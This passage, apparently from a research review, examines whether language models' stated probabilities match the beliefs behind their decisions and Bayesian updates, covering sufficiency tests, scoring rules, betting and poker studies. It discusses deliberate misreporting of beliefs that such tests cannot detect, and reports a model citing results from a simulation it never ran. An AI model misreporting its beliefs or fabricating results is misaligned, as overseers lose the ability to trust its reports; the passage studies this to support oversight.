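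The condition is also simple when there are only two states, such as ill and healthy, however many actions there are. Let d be the utility of an action if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. Then the average d of the actions the agent takes must not fall as its probability of illness rises:

Σₐ qₐ(p) × dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) × dₐ whenever p < p′

To apply this, Yamin and colleagues sort the reports into bins and calculate how often the model takes each action in each bin. The invented figures below use their three actions.

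| Average report in bin | Diagnose as healthy | Defer | Diagnose as ill | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.875 |

In the last column, d is 0 for a healthy diagnosis, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for an ill diagnosis. The average d rises at every step. But the model defers most in the middle, so a test that required each action's share to move in one direction would wrongly reject it.

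The analyst doesn't know the true values of d, so Yamin and colleagues use linear programming to find the values that make the smallest rise between bins as large as possible. For this table, that rise is 0.175. If the result is positive, some set of preferences makes the average rise whenever the action shares change. If it is zero, some set keeps the average from falling, but none makes it rise every time the shares change. If it is negative, no preferences fit. A model choosing between two actions would get a negative result if it treated 20% of patients at a report of 0.1, 60% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.9.

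### What passing both tests proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that the data satisfy both conditions if and only if there is a perturbed utility maximiser whose belief is exactly the reported one and who would produce the same joint distribution of reports, actions and diagnoses. No further test of those three quantities could then distinguish this maximiser from the model. Cyclic monotonicity lets us derive from the action shares a cost C that explains them. Sufficiency ensures that an agent who acts on the report alone would treat the same proportions of ill and healthy patients as the model did.

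This result is weaker than it may sound, because a model that reports a random number and then acts at random passes the sufficiency test. Its actions carry no information about anyone. Yamin and colleagues give this example to show that sufficiency isn't enough by itself. The random model also passes the weak form of monotonicity used in the equivalence result, because its action shares stay constant and the weak form only rules out a fall. The proof allows this because it relaxes the requirement on C from strictly convex to convex. An analyst should therefore also check that the model's actions vary with its reports.

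The equivalence holds for the report, the action and the diagnosis, but not for the evidence. Suppose a model's reports are all correct. Among 100 patients with a report of 0.5, it treats only the 50 who are over 60. Because the report already takes account of age, 25 of the 50 in each group are ill, so knowing the action doesn't help predict who is ill. If older patients are more common at higher reports, the share treated also rises with the report. The model then passes both tests even if it decides by age and never uses the probability. The equivalent rational agent would toss a coin for each of these 100 patients. A stricter test, which follows from the same theory, would check whether anything in the text predicts the action once the report is known.

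Passing also doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to a failure to falsify the report than to proof that the model holds the belief. Suppose a model with the same 20% threshold (odds of 1 to 4) always halves the odds when it reports. Its beliefs of 20%, 50% and 80% become reports of 11%, 33% and 67%. An observer will see the model start treating at a reported 11%, just as an honest model would if it counted a missed disease as 8 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 4.

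Economists know the general problem well. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows that, for any set of choices, one can replace the probability μ that the agent assigns to a state with another probability μ̃ and multiply the utilities in that state by μ ÷ μ̃. The product of probability and utility stays the same in every state, so the choices do too. With two states and unrestricted preferences, the tests of Yamin and colleagues accept any distortion that keeps the reports in the same order. They would even accept a model that always reported the probability of health as the probability of disease, because its choices would fit an agent who preferred to treat healthy people.

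### How known incentives help

Experiments with people usually deal with this problem by paying for accurate reports. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, which *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) defines as one under which no report has a higher expected score than the person's true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score. Someone who reports x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. If the person's belief is p, the expected payment is

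1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

which is highest at x = p. A person who believes 0.7 expects 79 cents from reporting 0.7, 75 cents from reporting 0.9, and 70 cents from reporting 1. Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. If the payment fell in proportion to the distance between the report and the outcome, the same person would expect 58 cents from reporting 0.7 and 70 cents from reporting 1, and would do best to exaggerate.

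The method requires assumptions about what people want. According to Tsakas, an ordinary proper scoring rule works only if people are neutral about risk and value money equally whether or not the event happens. Paying in chances to win a fixed prize removes the need for risk neutrality, but a party's supporter who enjoys predicting its victory may still exaggerate its chances. Tsakas adds another choice, between two lotteries that combine the prize with something known to make the event more likely, such as a donation to the party's campaign. This choice shows whether the report was too high or too low, but not by how much.

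Paying for a report can also distort the decision. Someone rewarded for correctly predicting how much they will improve from the first half of a test to the second might do badly in the first half on purpose. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) finds that such a person will still do their best if the reward for the test is large enough relative to the reward for the prediction. Yamin and colleagues ask for reports and decisions in separate conversations, so a model can't adjust its decision to make its report more accurate. Its report also can't influence the decision, as belief questions can with people.

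A language model can't receive a payment it is promised, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that it may not care about money anyway. Yamin and colleagues do tell models in one prompt that the answer will be scored by squared error, but they use this to check whether the report stays the same when the task is presented differently, since a rational agent's probability of disease shouldn't depend on how the answer is scored.

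The alternative is to tell the model the cost of each kind of error, as *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* does (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). The threshold rule given earlier then determines the right action for any stated belief. In one example, supporting a student unnecessarily has a cost of 100 and failing to prevent a dropout has a cost of 1,000, so the model should offer support when the risk of dropout is above 9.1%. If it states a 30% risk but withholds support, its decision contradicts its stated belief. The model also states its belief twice, once from the evidence alone and again alongside the decision, which shows whether the belief changed when only the costs were new. These tests can detect stated beliefs that are at the wrong level, as well as ones that are in the wrong order. However, like other inferences from decisions, they depend on the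 model using the stated costs when it decides.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria

Behaviour alone leaves much open, so Herrmann and Levinstein would look inside the model. Their *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes the following four criteria.

- **Accuracy:** what researchers read from the representation should be mostly true on subjects where they expect the model to be right. For degrees of belief, they should measure this with a proper scoring rule. The reason is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well.
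- **Coherence:** the degrees of belief should roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the representation should work across subjects. A method that worked for cities but not for numbers would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein include this partly for convenience, because researchers couldn't predict where to find a belief on a new subject if every subject had its own code.
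- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation, in the way an agent relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

No single criterion is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. Accuracy fell to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had been tracking something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could be about as consistent across sentences as one that tracks "this is true".

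Yamin and colleagues' framework tests something weaker than the use criterion, although they describe it as a practical version of that criterion. To check for use, Herrmann and Levinstein would alter the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. The model that treated by age would fail this test for its probability of disease, because altering that representation would not change its decisions. Yamin and colleagues only observe which reports accompany which actions, but their method also works on models whose internals are private.

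### What a test of belief updates would require

Neither approach establishes whether a model changes its beliefs properly. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave this out of their criteria. They describe Bayesian updating as the standard example of how beliefs at different times should relate, but note that philosophers disagree about whether any such requirement is binding and that methods for measuring belief change inside models are immature.

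Yamin and colleagues have one check that concerns new evidence. Before a test result arrives, the model's reported probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would report after each possible result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. If a positive result has a 40% chance and would raise the probability to 0.8, and a negative one would lower it to 0.3, the current report should be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. But this check compares reports only with other reports. Yamin and colleagues also point out that an agent can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability, so failing the check doesn't show that the reports are unfaithful.

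The following is an inference from their framework, not a method they propose. Applying the existing tests before and after each finding would not show whether reported updates match the updates behind decisions, because the tests check only the order of the reports. For example, a model might always halve its log-odds when it reports. Evidence that moved its belief from 50% to 80% would then move its report only from 50% to 67%. Its reports would understate every update by half in log-odds and still pass both tests.

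Measuring the size of an update requires decisions at several known costs, made in separate copies of the conversation before and after the finding. Suppose that before the finding, the model treats when the costs imply a threshold of 10% but not when they imply 20%, and that afterwards it treats at 50% but not at 67%. If it follows the stated costs, the finding raised its log-odds by between 1.39 and 2.89. A rise in its reported probability from 15% to 55% would be consistent with this, since it implies an increase of 1.94, but a rise from 15% to 20% would be too small, at 0.35.

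A constant error in the assumed costs would cancel out of the update, as the constant bias did for the report that doubled B. The error would not cancel if the finding also changed how the model weighed the costs, for example by making the disease seem more frightening.

A further difficulty is that the choice between asking another question and stopping breaks the rule that utility depends only on the action and the disease. The value of a blood test, for example, also depends on whether the patient has already had one, so two consultations with the same probability of disease can call for different actions. A fair test would have to compare points where the same questions and tests were still available, or include the remaining options in the description of the state.

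## Experiments that compare reports with decisions

### Whether decisions reveal more than reports

Yamin and colleagues ran their sufficiency and monotonicity tests on four diagnostic tasks. The structural heart disease task uses patient records from Columbia University Medical Center, and the diabetes task uses a US telephone health survey. For the other two tasks, a pediatrician built probability models of fever and of crying in infants, which let the researchers simulate patients and calculate their true risk. They sampled 200 patients for each task and repeated every question five times. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout, for 16 combinations of task and model.

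Each prompt describes a patient in one sentence, for example as a male inpatient aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his heart tracing. In a conversation separate from its report, the model says whether it can make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers convert these two answers into a diagnosis of ill, a diagnosis of healthy, or a deferral. The prompt does not specify how bad a wrong diagnosis or a deferral would be.

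All 16 combinations failed the strict sufficiency test, so the actions contained some information about the disease that was missing from the reports. Recalibrating the reports did not change this. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the action to a statistical model that predicts the disease from the report, and two measures of how stable the reports were on the 0 to 1 scale.

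| Model | Error reduction from knowing the action (95% interval) | Spread of reports when the question is repeated | Typical change when the prompt mentions scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.10 | 0.22 |

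In three of the four settings, then, a developer who already had the report would on average gain little from also learning the action. But the gain varied a lot. Knowing the action reduced the error by about 30% for Llama on diabetes and 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. For DeepSeek on crying, adding the action made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the statistical model had fitted noise.

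The strict test and the error reduction also rank the failures differently. The strict test's estimate of the missing information was highest for Llama on crying (0.42), where the error fell by 11%. The estimate was only 0.07 for DeepSeek on heart disease, where the error fell by twice as much. It is therefore safer to conclude that the reports omit some information than to rank the models by how much they omit.

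Sampling noise may explain some of these failures. When the researchers repeated the same question, reports from GPT-5 at high reasoning varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. But noise is a poor explanation for Llama's results on diabetes. Llama's reports varied by only 4 points when the question stayed the same, while they differed by about 25 points when the prompt added that squared error would determine the score.

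The monotonicity results were better. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the models clearly shifted towards diagnosing illness as the reported probability rose. Six more were consistent with the weaker condition that the shift never reverses. Only Llama on fever violated this condition, and only slightly (−0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1).

Diabetes was the weakest task, and no model had a clearly positive result on it. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the monotonicity margin was zero, and knowing the action improved prediction by 0.00%. Both results would be expected if the model took the same action for almost every patient. In that case, its good score on error reduction means little, because actions that hardly vary provide little information.

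Llama's results on crying show that the two tests measure different things. This combination had the largest monotonicity margin of the 16 (0.27) and the largest estimate of missing information. Llama's decisions moved in the direction its reports implied, but they also depended on other evidence about the disease.

### How well one report predicts many decisions

How well a model's report predicts its decisions is more relevant to a developer who wants to know what the model will do next. Smolin and Wilder measured this in September 2026 with newer models. Wilder also co-wrote the clinical study, and the new paper builds on that study's framework, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

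They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model considers whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which some players have secret roles, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher average outcome. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

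Three of the 16 questions about each case are about how likely the event is. The model answers one with a number, one with a choice on a five-step scale, and one with a choice between five ranges. The other 13 require a decision. One of these has no stated rule, and the other 12 express four probability thresholds in three ways each. With a threshold of 20%, for example, the model may read that it should screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, that a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or that a bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Anyone who wants the best average result should make the same choice in all three versions.

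Smolin and Wilder assumed a simple relationship between each decision and z, the single number that stands for the model's degree of belief about a case:

log-odds of answering yes = α + β × (log-odds of z)

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. Together they set the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β alone determines how sharply it switches there. If the switch comes at z = 0.2, then at z = 0.3 a model with β = 1 answers yes 63% of the time, and a model with β = 5 does so 94% of the time. The strongest models came close to a sharp switch. The analysis treats the stated probability as a noisy measurement whose average is z.

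For the most capable models, a single number per case accounted for 60–90% of the variation in answers that the researchers had held back, which would not be possible if a model's answers had little to do with one another. Using two numbers per case made no detectable difference. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the relationship on two domains and two of the three ways of stating a threshold, then tested it on the domain and wording they had left out, so the method probably had not just learned the quirks of particular prompts.

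Sixteen questions per case would be impractical in a diagnostic log, so the key result concerns the stated probability alone. The researchers predicted each of the other 15 answers twice, once from the stated probability and once from all the remaining answers. They scored both by how often the prediction ranked two cases correctly, where chance is 0.5, and compared how far each rose above chance:

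share recovered = (score from the stated probability − 0.5) ÷ (score from all other answers − 0.5)

If the full set scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.87, the share would be 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93%. The actual share was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones, whose decisions were also harder to predict by any method.

This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability reflects something that also guides its decisions. The figure slightly overstates the link between reports and decisions, since two of the 15 answers are themselves reports of likelihood. It is also based on ranking, so a model that always halved the odds when it reported would score just as well.

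Smolin and Wilder checked levels separately by comparing the threshold in the prompt with the value of z at which a model switched. GPT-5.6 Terra was the closest of the three models they show. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B often switched far from the stated threshold, and at different points for prompts that should have been equivalent. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the matching instruction. A developer could therefore use a weak model's log to rank cases, but not to infer that the model will act at 20%.

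The researchers also measured how much the decisions reveal about the true outcome beyond what z reveals. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a report of 0.5, this measure would be 30%. For highly capable models, the measure averaged under 5%. But the researchers inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested, so z already contains some of that decision's information. The result doesn't show that the stated probability alone would pass the sufficiency test.

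### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's reported confidence might predict its decisions because both depend on how likely its answer is to be right, or because both depend on how committed the model is to that answer, whatever the evidence for it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to distinguish these two explanations.

Kumaran ran a two-phase experiment on four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first phase, the model answers a question and, in a separate step, states its confidence in the answer, using one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. It isn't told that another decision will follow. In the second phase, it sees its answer again and either commits to showing it to a fictitious user or abstains, which replaces the answer with "I don't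 know."

The main measure is the decision–truth gap. It is the AUROC, the ranking score defined earlier, for predicting whether the model commits, minus the AUROC for predicting whether the answer is correct:

gap = AUROC(decision) − AUROC(correctness)

| Type of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten labels | 0.53–0.65 | 0.13 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.20 |
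| Token probability of the chosen option | 0.62–0.80 | 0.02 |

Stated confidence only weakly predicted whether an answer was right, but it predicted noticeably better whether the model would commit to that answer. Token probabilities predicted correctness and commitment about equally well. Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for over 98% of its answers to one set of questions, which made its stated confidence almost useless there.

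Kumaran acknowledges that stated confidence can predict the decision to abstain better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever that estimate is low, the estimate's errors affect the decision but not whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but predicted correctness hardly better than chance.

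Kumaran interprets the remainder as part of an internal readiness to commit, and supports this with experiments on the models' activations. The remainder could also include noise that affects both the report and the decision. Either way, the report predicted what the model would do better than it predicted whether the model was right. The same difference appeared in four reasoning models on four sets of questions.

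This mostly supports the faithfulness of the reports, but it makes a log less useful for explaining why a diagnostic agent stopped early. If an entry of 0.95 partly reflects the model's readiness to give its diagnosis, it predicts the stop without showing that the model was overconfident about the disease.

The experiment's results are also consistent with the sufficiency failures in the clinical study. Token probabilities helped predict abstention even after Kumaran controlled for stated confidence, and they uniquely accounted for a median of 11% of the explained variation. They were also the best predictor of correctness, so the decisions probably drew on some evidence about the answer that the stated confidence left out.

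### Bets and challenges

The least favourable results come from Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told the model the current probability on a betting market for each question and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its own estimate.

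The best bet follows directly from the model's belief. A model that thinks an event is more likely than the market does should bet on it, and otherwise it should bet against it. The right amount depends on the goal in the prompt. A bettor who wants the highest average winnings should stake everything. With logarithmic utility, which makes losses hurt more than equal gains help, the best stake is a fraction of the bettor's money:

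stake = (p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

Here p is the bettor's probability for the chosen side and m is the market's. If p is 0.554 and m is 0.454, the stake is 18.3% of the bettor's money.

In every version of the experiment, each model chose the side implied by its stated or token-based probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the opposite side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been. In a test with a fair coin and unfair odds, six of the seven models always picked the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models also staked exactly the right amount, so the models generally understood the task.

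The betting prompt includes the market's estimate, which the models didn't have when they gave their probabilities. A sensible forecaster would move towards that estimate. This would justify a smaller stake but not switching sides, since a forecast that moves part of the way from 0.7 to a market price of 0.5 is still above 0.5.

Sampling noise is a better explanation when the model and the market nearly agree. Suppose a model's estimate is on average 5 points above the market and varies with a standard deviation of 9 points, as reports from GPT-5 did in the clinical study. If the variation is normal, about 71% of its estimates will be above the market. If the model made a new estimate and bet honestly on it, the bet would match the side implied by its earlier report only 59% of the time.

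But noise of this kind can't push the match below 50%, so it can't explain the GPT models' results. Their choices of side were also stable, with a correlation of 85–90% between the two betting goals. The models may have a general preference for betting on Yes. The prompt may have encouraged this, because the only worked example in the version Pal and colleagues print is a bet on Yes. A model with that preference would contradict its report whenever it reported a probability below the market's.

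Pal and colleagues also tested whether models keep their confident answers more often than their doubtful ones when a user challenges them, for instance by writing that the answer is incorrect. They measured confidence from token probabilities or from the agreement among 100 sampled answers, so this part of the study doesn't test stated probabilities directly. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated a rank correlation between confidence and the rate at which the model kept its answer. A correlation of 1 means that the rate always rose with confidence, and −1 means that it always fell.

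GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions, GPT-4o mini 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Individual results varied much more. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when token probabilities were the measure of confidence, so it abandoned answers more readily the more confident it appeared. It scored 0.64 on the same questions when sampled answers were the measure. Whether its behaviour seems to contradict its confidence therefore depends heavily on how one measures confidence.

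Well-calibrated models did not always bet consistently with their beliefs. With token-based confidence, the better calibrated models tended to be slightly less consistent (correlations of −0.25 and −0.46), but with only seven models, a pattern this weak could easily be due to chance.

### Changes within a run

A diagnostic log follows one model through one consultation, so it matters whether a belief belongs to the model in general or to that particular run. Smolin and Wilder's experiment on repeated reasoning, mentioned earlier, tested this by branching. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five pieces of reasoning without asking for a number, then asked for a probability five times after each one. They divided the variation in the reports on each case into two sources:

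share due to reasoning = variance between pieces of reasoning ÷ (variance between pieces + variance within each piece)

A share of zero would mean that it made no difference which reasoning came first. The typical share is about one half, so two runs with identical evidence can arrive at different probabilities and still differ when the researchers ask again.

This leaves open whether the reasoning changed the model's decisions or only its reports. In a second experiment, the researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They predicted decisions from reports and reports from decisions, using answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the reports and decisions followed the same reasoning. The reasoning therefore moved reports and decisions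 together, as expected if the model's belief changed during the run.

Answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value, so part of the belief was common to all the runs. A fresh conversation would capture only that part. The experiment used only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, which were not among the strongest models in the study. It also introduced no new evidence, so it shows that beliefs can change within a run, but not that they change by the right amount in response to a test result.

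In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied changes over longer stretches of text. They asked models for their position on moral dilemmas and safety questions, put them through a debate or ten rounds of persuasion by another model, and asked again. They also measured behaviour before and after by giving the model a task in which each available action implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant would count as support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed.

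| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: behaviour | Persuasion: stated | Persuasion: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 |

The results are more mixed than the abstract suggests when it describes the changes in behaviour as aligned with the changes in stated belief. GPT-5 changed its stated positions much more often than its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. After reading long political texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its stated positions on political questions and 25.6% of its actions. Someone monitoring only its statements would have missed about half of the change in its actions. Even equal percentages would not show that a model's statements track its actions, because the model might have changed its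 statements on some questions and its actions on others.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the change in stated positions came early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. If diagnostic agents behaved in the same way, a log of their stated beliefs would level off while the beliefs behind their decisions were still changing.

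That condition is doubtful, because these were moral and political positions, not probabilities of a disease. A model's position on gun control can change because its values have shifted, without any change in its factual beliefs. The researchers also used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge which position an action implied, and its errors may explain some of the mismatch.

### Why the findings differ

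Model strength explains part of the disagreement. Weak models' reports left out more in the clinical study and predicted less in Smolin and Wilder's. Most of the models in the betting study are much weaker than GPT-5.6 Terra, and the reluctance to bet that Smolin and Wilder found in weaker models would produce some of the same inconsistencies. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model in 2025, and its bets also often contradicted its reports. Repeating the betting experiment on newer models, with examples of bets on both sides, would show how much of the problem remains.

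Another part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to measure. Every model failed the strict sufficiency test, yet one stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive power in the best models. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose that it acts on its reported probability for 95 patients in 100 and, for the other five, responds correctly to a symptom that the reported probability doesn't reflect. The reported probability predicts the model's decisions very well, but with enough patients the strict test will still detect the exceptions.

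The studies also differ in whether the report and the decision come after the same reasoning, and whether the model sees one before giving the other. When a model gives them in separate conversations, it may reason differently each time. The branching results suggest that this alone can make a report look less faithful than it would within a single run. In a diagnostic log, the entry and the next test usually come after the same reasoning, so they may agree more closely than the clinical study found. They may also agree because the model read its own entry before choosing the test. Smolin and Wilder's second branching experiment avoids both problems, because the report and the decision come after the same reasoning and neither is in the other's context.

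## Experiments that compare reports with Bayesian updating as evidence arrives

Most experiments on decisions give the model a fixed set of facts, so they can't show whether its probabilities change correctly when a new finding arrives. Researchers who study these changes usually compare them with Bayes' rule. Some use the model's written reports, others use token probabilities, and one group had a second model judge how confident a text sounded.

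### Three ways to score an update

The most direct score is the distance between the model's distribution and the reference posterior after each finding. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TVD = ½ × Σ |model's probability − reference probability|

In the three-disease case, the reference posterior after the finding is 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. The report that doubles B gives 0.15, 0.73 and 0.12, a distance of 0.16. A report of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, which rules out A completely, is only a little further away, at 0.24. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats ruling out A as far worse:

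KL = Σ reference probability × ln(reference probability ÷ model's probability)

It is 0.06 for the report that doubles B and infinite for the one that rules out A. Some researchers use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which stays finite because it compares both distributions with their average. All these distances depend on the model's prior as well as its update, so the report that doubles B is 0.16 away from the reference posterior even though its update is exactly right.

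Comparing changes in log-odds removes the starting point. For diseases A and B, the two quantities are:

observed update = ln(odds of B against A after the finding) − ln(odds before it)

expected update = ln(P(finding | B) ÷ P(finding | A))

The likelihoods can come from the design of the experiment or from the model. If they come from the model, the comparison tests whether its updates are consistent with its own likelihoods. Suppose the model estimates that the finding occurs in 60% of patients with B and 20% of patients with A. Its log-odds for B over A should then rise by ln 3, or about 1.10. A rise of 1.39 would match the reference posterior but not the model's own likelihoods.

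*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) defines the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient as the correlation between observed and expected updates. It measures whether stronger evidence produces larger updates, but not whether the updates are the right size. If three findings should change the log-odds by 1.39, −0.69 and 0.69, and a model makes half of each change, the correlation is still 1, even though the slope of observed against expected updates is 0.5 instead of 1.

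The martingale test doesn't require likelihoods. It uses the same property as Yamin and colleagues' check on new evidence, which is that a rational agent's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold next. For example, if a patient has an 80% chance of illness and a test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, a positive result (a 68% chance) should raise the probability of illness to 94% and a negative one should lower it to 50%. Weighted by the chance of each result, these average 80%.

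Now suppose that a model gives the test half its proper weight in log-odds. The two results lead to 0.89 and 0.67, which average 0.82. For a patient who starts at 20%, the average falls to 0.18. High beliefs therefore tend to rise and low ones to fall, and an observer could predict the direction from the starting belief alone. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure this with a regression over many cases:

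change in belief = M × (starting belief) + constant + error

The Martingale Score, M, is 0 for the model that weighs the test correctly, 0.06 for the one that gives it half the correct weight, and −0.22 for the one that gives it double. A model that never changes its belief also scores 0, so a score of 0 does not show that a model responds to evidence.

### When the experimenter knows the likelihoods

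Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, evidence over many turns. After each piece of evidence, they asked a multiple-choice question and read the token probabilities of the option letters, so none of the results concern probabilities that the models wrote down. They repeated each question with the options in different positions to cancel any preference for a letter.

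In the simplest task, the model sees 100 flips of a coin that may be biased. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the reference probability of heads after t flips is:

(1 + number of heads) ÷ (2 + t)

After three heads in four flips, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But small models often stayed too close to 0.5, while large ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

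The prompt may have caused some of the overshooting because it asks the model to predict the next flip. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is always heads, so a model that had estimated the bias perfectly could still put nearly all its token probability on "heads". Asking the model to write down its estimate of the bias would avoid this problem.

The same ambiguity affects a second task, in which the model sees 50 film ratings from an unknown user, works out which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the total variation distance from the reference fell from 0.61 to 0.45 for the user's type but rose from 0.28 to 0.53 for the rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models infer the type better but don't reliably use it to predict. In support of this, some predictions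 improved when a model was told which type it had judged most likely. However, the distance for the rating could also rise if a large model put most of its probability on its best guess. The reference also had an advantage, since it used the full spread of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) studied distributions that models write out. Their ProteinWorld task has eight invented classes of protein and six invented laboratory experiments, with made-up names and random probabilities, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. The prompt gives the prior, the probabilities that link classes to results, and all the results so far. The model chooses the experiments and states a new distribution after each one.

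Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged from the reference posterior after a few experiments. The newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. By the end of a run, they gave the true class on average more than 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal agent that chose its own experiments did.

Switching on reasoning reduced the KL divergence almost to zero for the three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In a harder version, the likelihoods have no exact formula and must be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, but then either reported results from one it had not run or used approximations that were too crude. Once it could run Python code, its distributions again came close to the reference.

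These results disprove the general claim that language models can't update by Bayes' rule. They don't show that a diagnostic agent does so in a consultation, where the patient's chart doesn't include how often each disease causes each symptom. The prompt in these experiments supplies every number the calculation needs, so finding the posterior is a math problem, and reasoning models are good at those.

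In poker, the cards have known probabilities, but the meaning of an opponent's bet depends on the opponent's strategy. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about the opponent's hand from Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model. They compared these with two reference posteriors, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the cards-only posterior, by a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.014 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.017), so it made little proper use of the betting. It also gave "trash" hands a 17% probability when the reference was 66%.

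In Ilanyan and Jain's experiment, the model changed its beliefs, but the changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06, and they were three to six times too large. Ilanyan and Jain call the beliefs "elicited", which could mean written numbers or token probabilities, so their result can't be counted as evidence about written reports in particular.

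### When the model supplies the likelihoods

Outside such artificial tasks, nobody knows the correct likelihoods, so researchers often take them from the model. Imran and colleagues did this using only token probabilities. They used ten categories, each with at least five possible classes, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. For each combination, they measured the probability the model assigned to the words for the class before and after the evidence, and to the words of the evidence given the class. They used a separate copy of the model for each measurement so that no answer could influence another.

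The table shows four of the models. The slope is the average change in the observed update for each unit of expected update.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
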